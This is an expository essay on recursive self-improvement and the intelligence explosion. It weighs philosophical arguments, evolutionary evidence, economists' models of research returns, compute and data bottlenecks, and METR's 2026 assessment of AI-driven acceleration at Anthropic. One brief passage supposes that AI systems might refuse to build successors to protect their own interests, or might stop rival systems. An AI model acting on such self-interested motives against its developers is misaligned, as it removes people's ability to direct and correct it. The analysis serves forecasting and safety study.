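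Thorstad, though, attacks a stronger claim than Chalmers defends. Thorstad's definition requires prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth, while Chalmers allows decades for each of his last two steps. In that time, AI could far surpass people through slower growth that would not meet that definition.

### Whether a mind can improve by thinking alone

Even if the ideas do not run out, an AI in a data centre might be unable to test them without outside help. Chollet argues more generally that intelligence develops through a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that children who grow up without human company don't acquire human abilities. In his view, civilization builds AI, and neither a single person nor a single superhuman brain could do it alone. In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but says it typically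 doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience to learn anything specific, but he says it doesn't follow that it needs so much that everything slows down. His main example in the MIRI reply is AlphaGo Zero, which took three days of playing against itself to surpass the skill at Go that people had built up over many generations. He also doubts that the size of civilization matters as much as Chollet thinks. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with advice from four chess masters.

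Go and chess are unusually favourable cases. Their rules are complete, a computer can play millions of games quickly, and every game has an undisputed result. AI research shares these advantages only in part. Yudkowsky allows for this, guessing that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times as fast, progress might be only fifty times as fast, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments. If he is right, experiments would be a severe bottleneck, but research would still accelerate greatly.

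A test from the summer of 2026 suggests that present AI systems have a more basic problem. Salvaggio describes how researchers asked AI agents to investigate questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without seeing the papers. The scientists who had submitted the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment but did badly at nearly everything else. They used feedback poorly and continued with approaches that had obviously stopped working instead of starting again.

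Salvaggio takes this as a sign that a closed loop of AI systems would fail to make progress. Such a loop needs a way to judge what counts as an improvement, and where no automatic check exists, people have so far supplied that judgment. He doesn't consider the problem impossible to solve. The test is good evidence about the agents of 2026, and a reason to doubt that better programming alone will supply research judgment. It doesn't show whether later systems will acquire that judgment from longer training on real research. Such training would still be experience of the world, though it might not be very slow.

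### What human evolution suggests

Nobody has watched an AI redesign itself many times over, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argues that if minds became steeply harder to improve as they got better, we should see this in the history of our ancestors, and that we don't.

By Yudkowsky's dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. The second step took less time than the first, whereas it might have taken ten times as long if each gain were far harder than the one before. He admits that the choice of fossils is somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks that brain sizes, tools and campfires also show steady or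 slightly accelerating progress.

Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If a mutation let a smaller brain do the same work, and extra thinking were of little use, evolution should have shrunk the brain and freed the energy for something else, such as the immune system. Brains grew instead, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that better "software" must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. The fourfold increase also counts against the idea that every modest gain in intelligence requires an enormous increase in hardware.

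The most serious objection is one he raises himself. Evolution may have been working much harder on brains towards the end, because our ancestors increasingly competed by outwitting one another. In that case steady progress could hide diminishing returns, just as a factory can keep up its output by hiring more and more workers. Yudkowsky answers with the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation that raises an animal's average number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and when it does spread it takes about

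2 ln(N) / s

generations, where N is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3% in a population of half a million, that is 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3%, it would be 8,750 generations, and the mutation would nearly always die out first. So if the benefit of each improvement had fallen very far, brain evolution would have almost stopped, however strong the competition.

This works only if reproductive success is a fair guide to intelligence, and Yudkowsky concedes that it might not be. If everyone preferred mates who seemed slightly cleverer, tiny mental gains could have led to many more offspring even if the returns in actual ability were diminishing all along. Chollet's emphasis on culture raises a similar difficulty. Much of what separates people from chimpanzees is accumulated knowledge, so the gap in achievement may greatly overstate the gap between the brains. Christiano's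 objection to comparing AI with human evolution also applies, since natural selection did not optimize for scientific ability.

The possibility that we exist by luck is less of a problem for this argument than for Chalmers's. Yudkowsky borrows an illustration in which many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, each of which normally takes longer than that. The few who succeed will tend to have opened the locks at fairly even intervals, even if one lock was ten times as hard as another. By the same reasoning, any wildly improbable steps on the way to intelligence should be spread across the billions of years of Earth's history. The last few million years are too short to be one of those steps. So although luck may explain why there were apes, it probably doesn't explain how quickly some of them became human.

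The evolutionary record makes it hard to believe that improving a mind becomes drastically harder between the ape and human levels. But the record contains no minds above human level, and natural selection improved brains from outside, whereas the proportionality thesis is about minds that improve their successors. To extend the argument beyond human level, Yudkowsky makes the plausible assumption that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just past that point. Only experience with AI systems that do research can test this assumption.

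### If the ability exists, will anyone use it?

Chalmers thought that if an explosion did not happen, the most likely reason would be motivational. People might decide not to build AI+, or governments might forbid it. AI+ systems might also decline to create successors, because their designers built them not to or because they saw that more powerful systems would threaten their interests.

A proponent could answer that a single AI+ that wanted to build its successors would be enough. Chalmers accepted this only if that system came first, since otherwise other AI+ systems might stop it. He was also unsure that prohibition could last. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first.

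## Whether AI can keep speeding up its own development

If people do let AI build its successors, the outcome depends on how fast research ability grows compared with how fast the remaining ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad described. Economists have measured these two trends in industries from farming to chipmaking, and several have now adapted their standard model of research to AI.

### The economists' model of research

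Charles Jones, an economist who studies growth, published the model in 1995. Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times the staff to make progress twice as fast. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed staff twice as long as the one before.

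AI companies have avoided that slowdown by hiring. Epoch AI estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Efficiency kept rising too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, their growth rates give the return to research, which equals λ/β:

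return to research = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

A return of 1 means that efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles.

AI contributes to its own development by supplying research labour. If AI does all the research, labour L equals the compute available to run it multiplied by its efficiency. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives the same exponent, r = 1 + λ − β, so with a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

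Near the threshold, the difference takes a long time to show. If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the return is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, efficiency has risen about a thousandfold and progress is twice as fast as at the start. If λ is 0.4 instead, the return is 0.8, and progress is half as fast after the same gain.

Full automation would bring a jump in speed in either case. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a company whose AI could do all its research would soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and conclude that the return is probably above 1. If so, progress would keep accelerating after the jump, and a company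 might build dramatically better AI within months on the chips it already had.

Other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a return of 0.83 for chess programs. Davidson and Houlden (2025) started from computer vision and estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.89 for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), but they put little trust in such figures because research effort is hard to count. Counting the papers in a field, for example, leaves out ideas that came from other fields.

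### A loop with three links

Jones's equation treats better algorithms as if they were extra researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add the steps between. Better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and that effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

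(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The elasticities are multiplied together because a gain passes through each link in turn. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%, the next round starts from a larger gain.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. For the response of capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across many models, a tenfold increase in training compute has gone with about 15 more ECI points. They define capability as e^ECI, so this corresponds to an elasticity of about 6.5. They assume that an improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as the same proportional increase in compute.

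Nobody has directly measured the remaining factor, the response of research effort. It must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to exceed 1. This means each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The best available comparison comes from Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers more recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

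By this estimate the product is about 0.56, so AI progress cannot yet sustain its own acceleration. But if the elasticities stayed constant while chips and staff kept growing, the feedback loop would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop (1/(1 − 0.56)).

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and changing a single input can reverse the result. They list published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort still triples annually and the capability elasticity stays at 6.5, the threshold moves as follows:

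| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, large models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the main estimate) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.10 | 7% |

The estimated 9% would already be enough at tenfold. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore have grown much faster than threefold, which would lower the return.

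The 9% is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity, and if the gain was only twofold, the figure would fall to about 4%. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the calculation used a different model's ECI score. But an average over 16 points may understate the latest gains. As a research assistant, GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by far more than GPT-2 did on GPT-1.

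The same paper also estimates this link another way and gets a similar answer. Older data on the trade-off between training and running AI imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. The gain for research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be between half and all of the budget. AI companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think companies still spend little on running AI compared with what they spend on staff and experiments.

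### When people still do part of the research

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. It finds that AI has to take over more of the tasks quickly and, at the same time, each chip has to get quickly better at the tasks AI already does, doing more work on them. If only the work per chip improves, the human tasks limit the pace of research. If AI only takes over more tasks, a company spreads the same chips over more work without adding any labour.

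Tadepalli estimates two returns, both of which have to exceed 1. The first is an efficiency return of 1.07, because he estimates that the work AI gets from a chip grows about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. The second measures the spread of automation, using METR's time horizon and the lengths of METR's tasks. He calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that was left to people, and that the return is 3.45.

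Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is growing mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

The capability figure is less reliable than its size suggests, because it is based on the assumption that the time a task takes people determines whether AI can do it. An afternoon spent choosing a research direction may be harder to automate than a week of coding. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

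### Software, chip designs and chip factories

The discussion so far concerns software running on a fixed number of chips. Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development: writing better software, designing better chips, and, with robots, building more chip factories. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself and how much it could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits.

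| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training new models: months | 50% | 10¹² |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Adapting factories and printing chips: many months | 65% | 10⁶ |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Building factories: years | 80% | 10⁵ |

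The slower loops are more likely to produce accelerating progress. In the past, each doubling of research on chips produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, although the return on human and AI thinking alone would be lower. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even a small improvement in their design makes growth accelerate. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three loops. Both estimates assume that AI has fully automated the work and that regulation, conflict or other human obstacles do not interfere.

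Two feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can accelerate together. This is the main idea of *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, a working paper that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues published through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in April 2026. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software improve 0.8% faster and chips 0.3% faster, while a 1% improvement in chips makes chips improve 0.7% faster and software 0.3% faster. Alone, software falls 0.2 short of the threshold of 1 for acceleration, and chips fall 0.3 short. Together they accelerate because the product of their effects on each other, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, is greater than the product of the two shortfalls, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

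Better AI can also speed up AI development by bringing in money. A company with better AI earns more or attracts more investors, and can then buy more chips and data. This already happens at AI companies, so development could still accelerate by this slower route if the software loop failed.

### How large a software explosion could be

Forethought estimates the limit on software progress by comparing AI with the brain. It assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take about 10²⁹ calculations to train. A person learns with about 10²⁴, so matching human efficiency would be a 100,000-fold improvement. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that a further ten-million-fold improvement is possible. Effective compute has lately grown about tenfold a year, so the combined improvement of 10¹² would equal about twelve years of progress at the recent pace.

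Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how much of that might happen quickly. They combined guesses about the jump at full automation, the return to research and the distance to the limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These figures are closer to informed guesses than to measurements, because the range for the return runs from 0.4 to 3.6.

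Forethought finds three sequences fairly plausible. In the gradual one, better software and chip design aren't enough to accelerate progress, so acceleration begins only when robots can build factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 but eventually becomes extremely fast. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress stalls until the slower feedback loops speed it up again. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. Forethought considers a takeoff in minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because compute is limited and a leading model takes about three months to train.

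Better algorithms could shorten those training runs, as Eth and Davidson point out, but a company has to choose how to divide the gain between faster training and better models. If training becomes eight times as efficient, the company can train the same model in 11 days instead of three months, or spend the three months training a better one.

### Compute for experiments

AI research needs chips as well as ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, those researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

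Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more thinking can replace experiments, for instance through more careful design, but if it is below 1, fixed compute limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. In a simple case where σ is 0.5 and people and compute have equal weight, an unlimited supply of researchers would only double the research effort. Software progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced, and in that case human researchers could have set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

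Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all, and examined how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would allow an explosion if the return to research is high enough. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

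The results differ because each calculation got cheaper, but models grew so much that full-size experiments still became more expensive, even compared with wages, and companies kept paying for them.

The data are not enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI, that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, which is a serious weakness because they were trying to estimate how companies choose that number.

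Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. This holds for experiments on a model of fixed ability. But if researchers need to test ideas near the frontier, better algorithms improve the experiments and the final model by the same proportion, so a company can run no more full-size tests than before. The number of useful experiments then depends on how small an experiment can be and still predict what will happen in a large model. If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

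An AI lab could get much better evidence by randomly varying how much staff and compute each team receives, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Algorithms that need large models

A shortage of compute could also limit the value of the ideas themselves. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with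 other researchers' estimates for the untested innovations, the total gain was less than a hundredfold.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If that trend held up to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances accounted for 88% of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain that the study could explain.

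Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from steady growth in compute. In an extreme version of this idea from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect until the company gets more chips. A chip shortage could also keep researchers from recognizing good ideas, because the benefits look small in small tests.

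The exact multiples are uncertain. The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling tests had about 29 million adjustable numbers, so the 352-fold figure extends their curve far beyond the sizes they tested. A better-tuned LSTM might also have done better.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but question what it implies for the future. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger and larger ones. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for ways to get more out of small training runs. University researchers have always had that reason, yet measured progress on small models has been slower. But they have also had far fewer people and much less money than the companies, so the comparison doesn't rule out much faster progress on fixed compute.

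### Data

In a 2025 essay, Beren Millidge argued that most of what people count as algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, AI that writes better training code could still run short of good material to learn from. Companies can also get some of these gains only once, such as those from removing duplicates and rubbish from their web text.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but the evidence they reviewed suggests a moderate effect. The makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency, but most of the older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another. Ho and colleagues argued in 2024 that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

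Practice tasks for reinforcement learning offer a more direct solution, since AI can help write them and companies are only beginning to learn how to make good ones. The supply of tasks will probably grow fastest where a computer can check the answers. Acceleration might therefore begin in narrow skills such as coding, without AI becoming equally good at most other work.

### Human judgement

AI may also run out of improvements it can find without help. METR tested this on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Agents found some speedups cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. People continued to find improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the lower branches. The agents' cost curve comes from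 a single run, so it is very uncertain how much they can improve training before they stall.

They also expect AI to help most with improvements that can be tested quickly and at low cost, which could produce a "growth spurt" and then a stall. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Redesigning the network might bring much larger gains, but testing a new design takes longer and costs more.

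AI's judgement is improving as well. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Better decisions mean fewer wasted experiments, which would ease the shortage of compute.

AI also doesn't have to replace human judgement completely for research to go much faster. If it takes over nine tenths of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the remaining tenth. In Tadepalli's model, this allows up to ten times as much research if AI labour is plentiful, even when no task can make up for a shortfall in another. With his central estimate of how far tasks can substitute for one another, the limit is about 370 times as much research.

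Those ceilings assume that ten times the hours bring ten times the results, which may not be true of judgement. Tadepalli himself finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If choosing what to work on depends on the insight of a few people, freeing everyone else to help choose will add much less.

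## What has been measured inside AI companies

Until late 2026, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research came from the companies themselves or from outsiders who had to guess. METR then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI contributed to any acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, although Anthropic removed much of what METR relied on.

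### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

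METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

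The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Unreleased models affected the result. METR had their scores and could date each one from the day most employees got access, though it did not ask to try the models itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. By his account, including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to about 1.9.

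METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

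Ruling out training compute leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of another author's post, describes an attempt to work out how much credit it deserves. The post assumes that

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company will also give them K times as much compute, because they have more ideas to test. AI then gets 55% of the credit for the resulting gain and compute gets 45%, so METR's 80% becomes 44% for AI and 36% for compute. The calculation assumes that extra chips always cost the same, which its author concedes is probably false. The split is also partly a matter of definition, since on this account Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made ideas easy to try. The split still matters for the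 future, because an acceleration that needs ever more chips will stop when chips run short.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This is especially true of the 80% figure, for which there is very little public evidence.

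METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, a point that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) emphasizes. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life" that this might soon change.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

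Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version, tried to work out how much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
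2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so progress in algorithms rises with the square root of each. To make algorithms improve two to three times as fast with no extra compute, labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten.

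Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, with chips and algorithms each contributing roughly threefold. Growing twice as fast would mean fitting two years of growth into one, or a hundredfold a year. If chips still contributed a little over threefold, algorithms would have to contribute about thirtyfold. That is about three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27.

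Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to putting researchers in a bubble where they experience ten days for every day outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, who would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain more exactly, as one where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking.

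The result depends heavily on how much overall progress has sped up. This table applies Cotra's first two steps, but not her third, to METR's different estimates. The calculation assumes that chips and algorithms used to contribute equally and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Overall progress, compared with the old rate | Progress in algorithms | Gain in labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
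| 1.1 times (METR's lowest) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times (METR's highest) | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Cotra finds some support in Anthropic's informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji reactions. In October, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

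Calculations based on the amount of code suggest a smaller gain. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His figure is a minimum and dates from July, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's.

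Her estimate would still have surprised many specialists a few months earlier. In April, Redwood Research thought Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to be giving even a fourfold gain in labour. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. Better models would speed up researchers more, so the next improvement would arrive sooner. In that case, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

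A simple example shows how the date could be so close. Suppose research already runs at twice its old speed, and its speed doubles again each time it makes as much progress as used to take a year. The first such step takes six months, the next three months, then six weeks, and so on. All the steps together take one year. If research instead stays at twice its old speed, that year brings only two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

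The example, like any extrapolation of this kind, depends on several assumptions. Each gain in capability has to keep speeding up research by enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Experiments have to get faster or use less computing power as the thinking speeds up, or researchers will end up waiting for chips. Progress on well-specified tasks has to bring the other abilities superintelligence requires, including judgement. The extrapolation also has to assume how much progress separates today's AI from superintelligence, which METR did not measure.

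Training a leading model takes three months, which is another obstacle. If every step in the example needed a newly trained model, no step could take less than three months, so the steps would last six months, three months and three months. The year would then bring three years' worth of progress, which is very fast but far less than the unlimited progress in the simpler version.

### Why a doubled rate is not yet self-sustaining

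METR's result cannot show directly whether Anthropic's progress sustains its own acceleration, because the company's staff, compute and other outside inputs are still growing.

A weaker feedback loop could also produce a doubling. Suppose every 1% gain in algorithms leads, through better AI, to a further gain of 0.64%, which leads to another in the same proportion, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8 times the original gain. Algorithms would then advance 2.8 times as fast as they would without the loop, roughly what Cotra's first step requires, and would stay at that pace as long as chips and staff kept growing. The 0.64 is still well below the threshold of 1, as was the 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' September calculation. METR's main figure is a single rate for the whole period since October 2025, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising at the end.

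Later measurements could help to distinguish a one-off change of pace from continuing acceleration. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several kinds of curve to capability scores over time. One is a straight line with a single bend, which represents a one-off change. Others, such as a quadratic or an exponential, keep getting steeper. If Anthropic's pace stayed at about twice the old rate through 2027, the bent line would fit better. Successive readings of 2, 2.5 and 3.2 times the old rate would favour a steepening curve.

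The next measurement may not be enough to distinguish accelerating progress from a steady pace. In the example with three-month training runs, accelerating progress would average about 2.7 times the old rate over the first nine months, compared with 2 times if the pace held steady. Both figures lie inside METR's present confidence interval.

Even a clear speedup in progress would not show its cause, because the company might be buying chips or moving them to research faster than before. The strongest evidence would be a period in which a company's progress sped up while its staff and research compute hardly grew. A chip shortage might create such a period. Otherwise, METR or someone with similar access would have to publish figures for research compute, which Anthropic's redactions currently make difficult. It would also help to know whether the time between internal models was getting shorter,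 since much of Ord's analysis depends on this.

### What Anthropic and Google report about themselves

Anthropic had published its own figures in June, in *When AI builds itself*. Most of them describe how much work people and Claude get done, whereas METR tried to measure how fast the models improve. The eightfold increase in code is a measure of work done, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

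The clearest progress was on tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result doesn't imply that a real training run would become 52 times as fast.

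Claude also did well on research into how reliably a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers, then scored each solution by how much of that gap it closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

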